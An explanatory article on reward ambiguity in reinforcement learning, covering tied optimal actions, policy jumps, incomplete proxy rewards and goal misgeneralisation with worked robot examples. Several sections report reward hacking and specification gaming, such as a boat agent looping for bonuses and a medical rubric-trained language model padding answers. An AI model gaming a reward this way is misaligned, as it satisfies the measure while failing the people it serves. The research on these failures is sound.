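# Reward ambiguity: how optimisation resolves underspecified or conflicting objectives

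## What an ambiguous reward is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical score, the reward. Engineers use this method to train robots and game-playing programs, and developers of large language models use it to improve their models' reasoning and make them behave more as people want. A designer decides beforehand what earns reward. The reward is ambiguous when the designer's reward, instructions or training data leave open which of several behaviours or goals the designer wants. Training still produces one behaviour, so something other than the designer's intention determines which.

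### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state, which describes the situation (for example, where a robot stands and what it carries). The system takes an action, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The system's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy.

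Training aims at a large total over time, so a high reward at one step may be worth giving up for more later. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Chance can give the same policy different totals on different occasions, so researchers compare policies π by their expected total, written J(π). An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. The highest achievable J is a single number, but several policies may reach it.

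Training also covers only some situations. In deployment, the system encounters others, and its policy still produces actions in them, although no reward ever corrected it there.

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mail room to a row of loading docks. Its designer gives it 1 point for each parcel delivered to the right dock and nothing for anything else. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a parcel that arrives after 20 steps adds 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818, to the total, and one that arrives after 21 steps adds about 0.810. The discount factor slightly favours faster delivery, whether or not the designer thought about speed.

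### Four gaps in one reward

Two corridors lead from the mail room to the dock, and each takes 20 steps. Both routes add 0.818 to the total reward, so the reward function gives no reason to prefer either one. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, describes such ties using the set of optimal actions in a state, which are all the actions that still allow the best possible total. At the fork between the corridors, that set contains two actions. Xu argues that sets with more than one optimal action are common in language models, because many different chains of reasoning can end in the same correct answer.

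The robot's wheels can also leave scuff marks on the floors, and the reward function has no term for them. Unlike the corridors, the scuff marks may matter a good deal to the designer, who simply did not think of them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) traces omissions of this kind in robot teaching to the limits of human attention. In one of its examples, a person shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human, so the demonstrations mislead the robot about how much that distance matters.

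Training can leave the objective ambiguous even when the reward function is exactly right. Suppose every parcel in training is red and goes to dock 3. "Take each parcel to the address on its label" and "take red things to dock 3" then earn the same points throughout training. A blue parcel addressed to dock 5 would distinguish the two objectives, but training doesn't include one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. Their example is a model that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, predicting whether the code is correct and predicting the engineer's verdict are the same task.

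Finally, suppose the designer wants speed and quiet, but the motor is louder at higher speeds. A fast trip scores 8 for speed and 2 for quiet, and a slow trip scores 3 and 6. If the designer weights the scores equally, the fast trip wins 10 to 9. If quiet counts double, the slow trip wins 15 to 12. Saying that both matter doesn't determine the weights. Writing down specific weights gives training a definite target, but they may reflect a decision the designer never consciously made.

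"Reward ambiguity" also has a narrower meaning in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. There it means that many reward functions can induce the same expert policy (*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A related term in machine learning generally is "underspecification", which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies to any training procedure that could return many different models that perform about equally well on fresh data of the kind used in training. The broad sense of reward ambiguity includes both of these, as well as conflicts between stated criteria.

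### How ambiguity differs from its neighbours

A misspecified reward does favour a particular behaviour, but one the designer does not want. If the robot can avoid scuffing the floor without taking longer, the reward function does not determine whether it leaves marks. If a tight, scuffing turn saves one step, scuffing earns 0.818 and avoiding marks earns 0.810, so a well-trained robot will scuff. The same reward function is therefore ambiguous on one floor plan and misspecified on another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes more generally that misspecified goals often come from under-specification.

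A Lego-stacking task is a borderline case between an ambiguous reward and a misspecified one. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that was meant to put a red block on top of a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over. They class this as misspecification, which seems fair because flipping is plainly not stacking. But stacking the block properly raises its bottom face too, so the reward function allowed both results. Flipping was also much easier, which probably influenced the outcome as much as the reward did.

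Noise is measurement error. If the scanner at the dock misses one parcel in ten at random, the robot's reward fluctuates, but correct delivery still has the highest average reward, and more trials give a better estimate of that average. But more data of the same kind does not resolve ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions may fit human demonstrations or comparisons equally well even with infinite data.

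A reward made only of noise is a borderline case. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes training language models on rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1, whatever the model answers. Every answer then has the same expected reward, one half, but the individual draws still change the model. In a related experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints (saved states of a model's weights) on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint improved more than the other, and since the data were the same, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves.

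Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the measured reward at the expense of the intended objective. For example, a boat-racing agent circled to hit bonus targets instead of finishing the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) defines when this is possible. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected total reward under one function and lowers it under the other.

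The reward in their cleaning robot example is both hackable and ambiguous. The owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen but gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and nothing for the other rooms. Any policy that cleans the attic earns the maximum reward, so cleaning the whole house is optimal, but so is cleaning only the attic. The reward is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its reward from 0 to 1 while reducing the number of clean rooms from two to one. If the owner rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom and forgets only the kitchen, no switch can raise the reward while reducing the number of clean rooms, but the reward still doesn't determine whether the robot cleans the kitchen.

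Goal misgeneralisation is a possible consequence of ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for a system that received correct feedback in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. A robot that smoothly carries a blue parcel for dock 5 to dock 3 would be an example, but one that drives into a wall when it sees blue would not, because it isn't acting competently. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method may return any agent that is fully capable in the training situations, and those situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, the method may return an agent that misgeneralises. This isn't certain to happen, since the robot could happen to learn to read labels, in which case the ambiguity would do no damage.

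In other experiments, it is unclear whether anything has gone wrong. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes in which the red line blocked the way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation only if the designer meant lines and not gems. The training reward was compatible with either, so whether the agent misgeneralised depends on an intention that is not part of the experiment.

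### What "arbitrary" means

D'Amour and colleagues write that an underspecified procedure returns "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from among the equally good ones. The choice always has a cause, but it is arbitrary in the sense that the cause has nothing to do with what the designer wants. At the fork between two equal corridors, for example, the robot's software might take whichever action comes first in its list, and "left" may come before "right" because a programmer typed it first. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) mentions a real counterpart, in which many reward functions fit the demonstrations and a solver may return a degenerate one depending on its tie-breaking rule.

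The maze with the yellow line is a rare case where such a cause can be traced. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) rebuilt the maze in a simpler form and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which fixed each agent's initial network weights and its set of training mazes. When the agents then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly favoured the gem. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went for the line and others still went for the gem, so the first result doesn't show a general tendency to go by colour.

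Their proposed explanation is that the network receives the image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either. An agent that relies on the green grid will still pick out a green line, while one that relies on the red grid will head for the yellow gem. To check this, they trained a new batch of agents in mazes with plain black backgrounds and compared each agent's choices in two tests, green line against red line and yellow gem against red line. The first choice accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (an R² of 0.56). This was a clear relationship but weaker than they had expected, so the colour grids are probably only part of the explanation. In a further set of 512 agents trained on a white line and differing only in their random seed, exactly one combined high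 competence with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line.

Behaviour outside training can still be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents on one or two goal objects in sequence and recorded what each did when it met pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. For each agent, they gave every object a single score, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Shape tended to matter more than colour, whereas colour mattered more in Langosco and colleagues' maze. The two studies used different images and training set-ups, and neither result looks like a general law, but both show regular behaviour that the reward did not specify.

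The seed also affects some aspects of behaviour more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three fine-tuning runs of a language model that differed only in the seed. All three models wrote their reasoning in Greek every time, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but they show that a developer who trained only once could not have known that this figure depended partly on the seed.

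### When ambiguity is harmless

Ambiguity is harmless when every reading of the reward leads to behaviour the designer would accept. In the two-corridor example, the parcel arrives at the same moment by either route, and the designer has no preference between them. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalise this condition for learned rewards. Some freedom is useful, since a designer who had to specify every movement would have little need for learning. Krakovna and colleagues cite the Go program AlphaGo's Move 37 as a welcome solution that nobody had specified. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol.

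But the condition has to hold in deployment, where circumstances can change. If an office opens along the left corridor and its staff need quiet, a robot that always goes left becomes a nuisance, although neither the reward function nor the robot has changed. The red parcels are harmless as long as every parcel is red and bound for dock 3. A high score in training doesn't show that the condition will continue to hold, because every remaining reading of the reward earns that same score. D'Amour and colleagues therefore use stress tests, which are inputs chosen to reveal differences that ordinary test data do not, to compare models whose training differed only in choices such as the random seed. They found that such models could behave very differently under these tests in every application they examined, from medical imaging to language processing.

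## Ties: when several behaviours earn the same reward

The robot at the fork between two equally long corridors faces a tie. To define ties precisely, reinforcement learning uses the optimal action value, written Q*(s, a). This is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible afterwards. The set of optimal actions contains every action with the highest such value:

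A*(s; R) = { a : Q*(s, a) = max over b of Q*(s, b) }

The R shows that the set depends on the reward function. A policy is optimal if it only takes actions from these sets, however it chooses among the actions within a set. Always going left, always going right and tossing a coin on each trip are therefore all optimal.

### Smooth values, jumping policies

Xu's *The Policy Cliff*, a preprint from July 2025, examines how small changes in the reward affect this set. If no step's reward changes by more than ε, the optimal values themselves change by at most ε/(1 − γ), because the change can recur at every step and its discounted sum ε + γε + γ²ε + … equals ε/(1 − γ). The optimal values are therefore Lipschitz continuous in the reward, with constant 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.0001 per step moves no value by more than 0.01.

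A small change in the reward can't make a clearly bad action optimal. It can lower the best action's value by at most ε/(1 − γ) and raise the bad action's value by at most the same amount, so the bad action stays worse if the original gap is more than 2ε/(1 − γ). But a small change can remove actions from the set of optimal actions.

Suppose two corridors are each worth exactly 1, ignoring discounting, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for the left one. The best achievable total rises by only 1%, to 1.01, but the left corridor becomes the only optimal choice. A robot that always went right must now always go left to remain optimal, and the same would be true if the bonus were one billionth.

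Xu proves that such a jump is possible at any tie between a finite number of actions. Altering the reward and calculating the new values would be awkward, because each value depends on all the later ones. The proof therefore works backwards from the values to the reward:

1. Take the optimal values under the original reward and raise the value of one tied action by ε, leaving the other tied actions alone.
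2. Find the reward function that produces these new values. The Bellman equation sets an action's value equal to its immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value in the next state, so subtracting that second term from the value gives the reward.
3. Check the size of the change. The new reward function differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ), which can be as small as one likes.

Under the new reward, the chosen action is the only optimal one in that state, so a rule that picked a different action at the tie has to switch to it.

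Choosing at random among tied actions doesn't prevent the jump either. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. For a policy that chooses among m tied actions with equal probability, the distance is (m − 1)/m, or 0.5 for two corridors and 0.9 for ten equally good answers. The policy changes continuously if the optimal action is unique under the original reward and under all rewards close to it. When several rewards are combined in a weighted sum, a slight change in the weights can cause a similar jump from one extreme to the other.

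### Smoothing the jump

Entropy regularisation removes the jump by rewarding the policy for being random. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero when the policy always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. Training maximises the reward plus α times the entropy, where the temperature α is positive. This objective has a single best policy, the softmax, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/α). Here Q includes later entropy bonuses as well as reward.

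At a temperature of 0.1, corridors worth 1.01 and 1 receive weights of e^10.1 and e^10. The robot takes the favoured corridor on e^0.1/(e^0.1 + 1) of its trips, or about 52.5%, compared with 50% before the bonus. This share rises to 73% at a temperature of 0.01 and to above 99.99% at 0.001, where the bonus decides the choice almost completely, as it does under strict maximisation.

Xu proves that if the reward changes by at most ε, the softmax policy shifts by a total variation distance of at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). For a single choice with no later steps (γ = 0), this bound is 0.05 in the corridor example, and the actual shift is 0.025. The bound is much weaker for long tasks. With γ = 0.99 and a temperature of α = 0.1, it equals 500ε, so a reward change of 0.002 already raises it to 1, the largest possible total variation distance.

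Smoothing also makes the robot sometimes choose worse routes. If a third corridor is worth 0.8 and the other two are worth 1, the robot at temperature 0.1 takes the third corridor on about 6% of trips. Xu acknowledges this drawback and notes that it matters most in tasks that need precision.

Developers of language models often use a related method. They penalise the model for moving away from its base model, the version from which reinforcement learning started. The size of the penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this penalty:

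π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, and β is the strength of the penalty. Two answers with the same reward have the same exponential factor, so they keep the ratio they had in the base model. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and β = 0.1, the wrong answers almost vanish, and the two correct ones end up at about 75% and 25%. The split between tied answers therefore comes from the base model's earlier training, and the designer of the reward may never have looked at it.

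### Breaking a tie on purpose

A designer who cares which of the tied behaviours the system learns can use the same sensitivity to small reward changes. Xu shows that an arbitrarily small change in reward can make any tied action strictly better than another. For instance, a developer could add a small bonus for answers in a structured data format when free text would be just as correct.

Length is another common case, because a short derivation and a long one earn the same reward if only correctness counts. Xu discusses an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck, who gave a language model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted 0.0003 for each token (a word or piece of a word) its output ran over or under the target length stated in the prompt. The model learned to keep to the target and solved more problems than a baseline model with a hard length limit.

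Such a penalty acts as a tie-breaker only while it is small. An answer that misses the target length by 100 tokens loses 0.03, which is too little to outweigh the reward for correctness. An answer that misses by 3,400 tokens loses 1.02, so even if it is correct, it scores lower than a wrong answer of exactly the target length.

The corridor bonus has the same problem once rewards are discounted again. Suppose the robot receives its 0.01 bonus on entering the left corridor, and an obstacle later makes that corridor one step longer. Going left then earns 0.810 + 0.01 = 0.820, against 0.818 for going right, so the robot takes the slower route. A safe tie-breaker must be smaller than the smallest difference in the main reward that the designer wants to preserve.

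### How often exact ties occur

An exact tie would be a coincidence where the reward includes a finely measured quantity such as energy use, or where a reward model outputs a score with many decimal places. If rewards can be any real number, two behaviours will almost never earn exactly the same total, and the slightest adjustment separates any that do.

But many rewards are much coarser. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so every chain of reasoning that ends in the right answer earns the same. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows that the training objective then becomes the total probability of a correct solution. If a problem has three correct solutions, a model that always gives the first one scores 1, and so does a model that gives each of them a third of the time. The designer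 creates these ties by grading only the final answer.

Near-ties also matter in practice, because an error of 0.002 in the reward model can reverse the choice when one behaviour is better by only 0.001. A learner that estimates rewards from noisy samples may also be unable to tell a near-tie from an exact one. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) gives an example with two policies. One earns an average of 2 per step in the long run and the other earns 2 + θ, where θ is an unknown number close to zero. If θ is exactly 0, which no statistical test can establish, the policies tie on the long-run average and the first is better because it earns more at the start. If θ is even slightly positive, the second is better.

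Their algorithm handles this by treating actions within a small margin as tied and shrinking the margin as data accumulate. Its probability of recommending a wrong policy falls towards zero, but in a case like θ = 0 it can never certify that its recommendation is right. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learner can certify its recommendation in finite time only if the problem has a unique Bellman optimal policy. A policy is Bellman optimal if no one-time departure from it would improve the long-run average reward or, when that average stays the same, the early rewards. When θ is 0, only the first policy is best, but at least one other also passes this weaker test. Longer training is therefore an unreliable way to discover ties, although a designer can tell from reading a right-or-wrong reward function that it will produce them.

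### What breaks ties during learning

Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the order of actions in a program's list affects which of two tied policies it learns. Their task had three states, with two actions in each. Every outcome carried three reward numbers, and the utility was twice the first number minus the product of the other two. In state A, action 1 led to state B and action 2 led to state C. The four possible policies were:

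| Policy | Route | Rewards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A to B, then action 1 | (7, −1, −5) | 9 |
| 1 | A to B, then action 2 | (7, −5, −1) | 9 |
| 2 | A to C, then action 1 | (8, −3, −3) | 7 |
| 3 | A to C, then action 2 | (0, −5, −5) | −25 |

Policies 0 and 1 are equally good. Vamplew and colleagues trained three versions of a learner that keeps a table of estimated values, running 100 trials at each combination of learning rate and exploration rate. One version broke ties in favour of the lower-numbered action, and when it reached an optimal policy, that policy was usually Policy 0. Another favoured the higher-numbered action and reached Policy 1 more often than Policy 0. Both versions had the same reward and environment.

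The third learner broke ties at random and often settled on Policy 2, which isn't optimal. Because it sometimes took action 1 in state B and sometimes action 2, its estimate for going to B drifted towards the average of the two outcomes, (7, −3, −3). That average has a utility of only 5, so going to C looked better. The lower-number rule ended in Policy 2 in 1,493 fewer trials than random tie-breaking (almost 30% of the total), and the higher-number rule in 1,385 fewer. This failure requires a non-linear utility like the one here. With a single ordinary reward, two tied actions have the same average value, so mixing them does no harm.

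A deliberate tie-breaker also worked. When Vamplew and colleagues lowered the first reward number of action 2 in state B by 0.0001, even the random learner reached Policy 0 in almost all trials. They suggest that a fixed order is acceptable because a user with a preference would presumably have included it in the utility function. But when the reward is ambiguous, the user may have left a preference out.

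Larger systems usually learn a policy directly, by adjusting the probabilities of actions, and the form of the update affects how they resolve a tie. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, study a method in which a critic estimates the value of each action and an actor adds a multiple of that estimate to the action's score. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. All scores start at zero, so the robot initially chooses both corridors equally often. If the critic's estimates are accurate, both scores then grow by the same amount, and the robot continues to divide its trips equally even without an entropy bonus.

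Their theorem compares every policy reached during training with the optimal policy of highest entropy, which divides its choices equally among tied actions. With high probability, the KL divergence between them never exceeds ln k + 1/(1 − γ)², where k is the number of actions. The theorem has several conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
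- Rewards and transitions are linear functions of the features that describe a state and action.
- The policy is a softmax of linear scores, with all weights starting at zero.
- At least one optimal policy can get from any state to any other.
- The step sizes and the number of critic updates follow a prescribed schedule.

Even where these conditions hold, the guarantee is loose. At a single fork with γ = 0.5, the limit on the divergence is about 4.7, so the robot could still take one of two equal corridors on only 1 trip in 48,000. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 10,001, which hardly restricts the split. The theorem therefore puts a fixed limit on the method's distance from an even split, but does not show that this distance is small.

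Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, reach nearly the opposite result for ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward. They consider a softmax policy that chooses directly among outcomes. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

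Suppose the robot goes left on 45% of trips, right on 35% and into a dead end on 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both corridors have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is 0.45 × 0.2 − 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.02. This is positive, so the left corridor's lead grows even though both corridors earn the same reward.

The two results differ because the methods update scores differently. Hu and colleagues' actor adds the estimated value to each action's score regardless of how often the policy takes that action. In ordinary gradient ascent, an outcome's score changes in proportion to its current probability, so an outcome that is ahead early gains faster than the others.

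Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable, and describe the lead as growing exponentially. For exact ties, their equation implies slower growth. As the robot learns to avoid the dead end, the average reward approaches 1, the advantage of both corridors approaches 0, and the drift weakens. Without a dead end, the advantage would be zero from the start, and exact gradient ascent would leave the split unchanged.

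Real training, however, estimates the gradient from samples, so chance can put one behaviour ahead even when all start equal. Lochab and colleagues study this in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for training language models that samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In a small artificial task with three correct outputs, GRPO concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start. When all three started equally likely, it concentrated on whichever happened to be sampled more often. The other correct outputs then become hard to recover. With eight samples per problem, a solution with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups, and it isn't reinforced in the rest.

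Both groups propose ways to keep probability on all the tied answers. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers. On five mathematics benchmarks, this made models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters more likely to find a correct answer within several attempts, while first-attempt accuracy stayed competitive. Sinha and colleagues divide each outcome's reward by its probability, so that the probabilities become proportional to the rewards. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the modified version covered all four. All the methods in that test had an entropy bonus, so a bonus alone does not ensure the even split that the softmax formula gives at the optimum. The correction also has a drawback when rewards are unequal, because an outcome with half the reward of another still receives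 half as much probability.

### How far the theory reaches large models

Large language models never reach an exact optimum, because their softmax gives every answer some probability and developers stop training after a limited number of steps. In the gradient equation above, one of two near-tied corridors gains on the other at a rate proportional to the difference in their rewards. A bonus of 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as long as a bonus of 1 to move an even split to 90:10. After a short training run, the split may change gradually with the size of the bonus, instead of jumping to one corridor as soon as there is any bonus.

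GRPO can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. It divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose four of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other four are wrong and earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of about +1 and the wrong ones about −1. If all eight answers are right but four earn a formatting bonus of 0.01, the average is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again close to +1 and −1. Without the bonus, they would all be zero. Once a model solves a problem reliably, a tiny bonus can therefore change it about as strongly as correctness did before.

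In practice, the starting model also limits how far training moves the policy. In experiments with language and robotics models, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours solutions close to the original model in KL divergence, whereas supervised fine-tuning on given examples can end up arbitrarily far away. The closest policy that gives only correct answers would keep the probabilities of those answers in their original ratios. In Lochab and colleagues' experiments, which had no KL penalty, those ratios became more unequal. The findings are compatible because a model can drift towards one correct answer and still stay closer to its starting point than it would under supervised fine-tuning.

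Direct evidence for policy cliffs in large models is thin. Xu reports one controlled test on a 72-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, trained with separate reward models for safety, human values and general tasks. A slight modification to the safety reward model led to large shifts in scores on safety and values benchmarks that differed from the training data. Removing about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal also changed the results considerably. Xu doesn't say how large the modification was and describes only one trained model for each condition, so some of the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. However, two training frameworks gave comparable results, which makes pure chance less likely. Xu also concedes that the theory leaves out the noise of real training and lacks systematic empirical tests.

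## Considerations the reward does not mention

The delivery robot's reward has no term for scuff marks. As the tight-turn example showed, this makes scuffing the floor and keeping it clean equally good options only when keeping it clean doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

Protecting something the reward doesn't mention usually takes time, energy or attention that could have earned reward elsewhere. Optimisation then removes the protection, because moving that effort to a rewarded purpose raises the total reward. The system may therefore not leave unmentioned things alone, even if its designer expected it to.

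### Ten hours and two jobs

Suppose a robot has 10 hours to split between deliveries, a, and floor care, b. The true value to the owner is √a + √b. The square roots express diminishing returns, since the first hour of either job is worth 1 and the tenth only about 0.16. The reward, however, is just a. The robot starts with 3 hours of deliveries and 7 of floor care, and training gradually moves hours to deliveries:

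| Deliveries (a) | Floor care (b) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving the first two hours from b to a raises the true value, because the robot was making too few deliveries. The true value changes at a rate of 1/(2√a) − 1/(2√b) per hour moved, which is about +0.10 at the start, zero at the even split and −0.33 at (9, 1). Moving the last hour lowers it by 0.84. The reward rises by 1 for every hour moved, so a designer who watches only the reward can't tell when moving more time starts to do harm.

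### The theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show how general this pattern is. They model the world as a list of L attributes, all of which a human values, and assume the following:

- The human's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- A constraint limits which states are possible. It has the form C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute, so having more of anything uses up some of what is available.
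- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's reward, or proxy, is continuous and rises with each attribute it covers, but it covers fewer than L of them.
- The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the constraint, and eventually pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or upwards without limit if there is no highest value.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the final state would not have been the best one for the proxy.

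This may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. In the ten-hour example, floor care can't fall below zero hours, so the true value can't fall below 3.16. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no such limit. If, for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u to the human is compact (closed and bounded), then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level or lower, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set for some level is not compact, the robot can fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy without utility staying below that level.

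The main direction of the proof takes three steps:

1. Among the possible states worth at least u, find the one with the highest proxy value. Compactness guarantees that it exists.
2. From that state, lower an unmentioned attribute and raise a rewarded one. This is possible if the unmentioned attribute has room to fall, and it gives a still higher proxy value.
3. The highest proxy value therefore lies beyond anything achievable with a utility of at least u. A robot that keeps approaching it must end up in states worth less than u.

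Two variants of the example show what compactness excludes. Suppose a and b must still add up to at most 10, but either can go below zero. If the true value is simply a + b, the robot can push a up and b down indefinitely while the total stays at 10. The set of states worth at least 10 is then unbounded, so it isn't compact, yet the human loses nothing. If the true value is −e^(−a) − e^(−b), the even split (5, 5) is worth about −0.01, (15, −5) about −148, and (20, −10) about −22,000. Extra units of a soon add almost nothing, while each further unit taken from b lowers the value by more than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such diminishing returns are enough for compactness if utility and constraint are both sums of separate terms and each unit of every attribute uses up at least some minimum amount of the budget.

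"Consequences of Misaligned AI" illustrates its model with a system that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with all four at 5. Rewarding only the sum of any two, such as revenue and engagement quality, first raises the total and then lowers it. At the optimum for that reward, those two are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

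How far this carries over to real systems depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the constraint rises with every attribute, so protecting any attribute leaves less room for the others, and the harmless kind of omission can't occur. Real rewards leave out many things that don't compete with the rewarded ones. Second, the robot optimises to the limit, whereas developers stop training after a finite number of steps. A robot that stopped at (5, 5) would have done only good. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among the work on limiting optimisation power as a safeguard. The reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the work, include a summary that records doubts about whether it applies to current real-world settings (NeurIPS, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2020).

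The same model also includes ways to avoid this loss. If the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true utility does. In the ten-hour example, this rule would stop the robot from moving any hours, which prevents the loss but also gives up the gain. Alternatively, the human can keep changing the proxy to cover whatever currently yields the most value per unit of resource. In the example, the human would reward deliveries at (3, 7) and stop at (5, 5). This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to respond.

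### Checklists as rewards

Training on rubrics is a practical test of what happens to qualities the reward does not mention. No program can check whether an answer to an open-ended question, such as a request for medical advice, is right, so developers write a checklist of criteria for each question, called a rubric. A judge model then assesses which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share met.

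Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 science questions. In each field they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models from different companies served as a reference panel and took no part in training.

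To measure the training judge's errors, the researchers checked every 25 training steps what share of the criteria newly credited to the model the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The other comparison tested whether the rubrics themselves captured quality. The panel compared the medical model trained with the strong judge to the same model before training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. Ratings for completeness rose by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, but ratings fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The science model trained with the strong judge came closest to parity with its own base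 model when the judge had no rubric, but it still won only 37.6% of those comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics leave out. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% concerned the absence of errors or other faults. During training, the model met more of the criteria that reward content (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the criteria about faults (49.6%, down from 51.6%). Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Answers that met more of the content criteria also contained more false claims, mostly because they were longer and made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false hardly changed.

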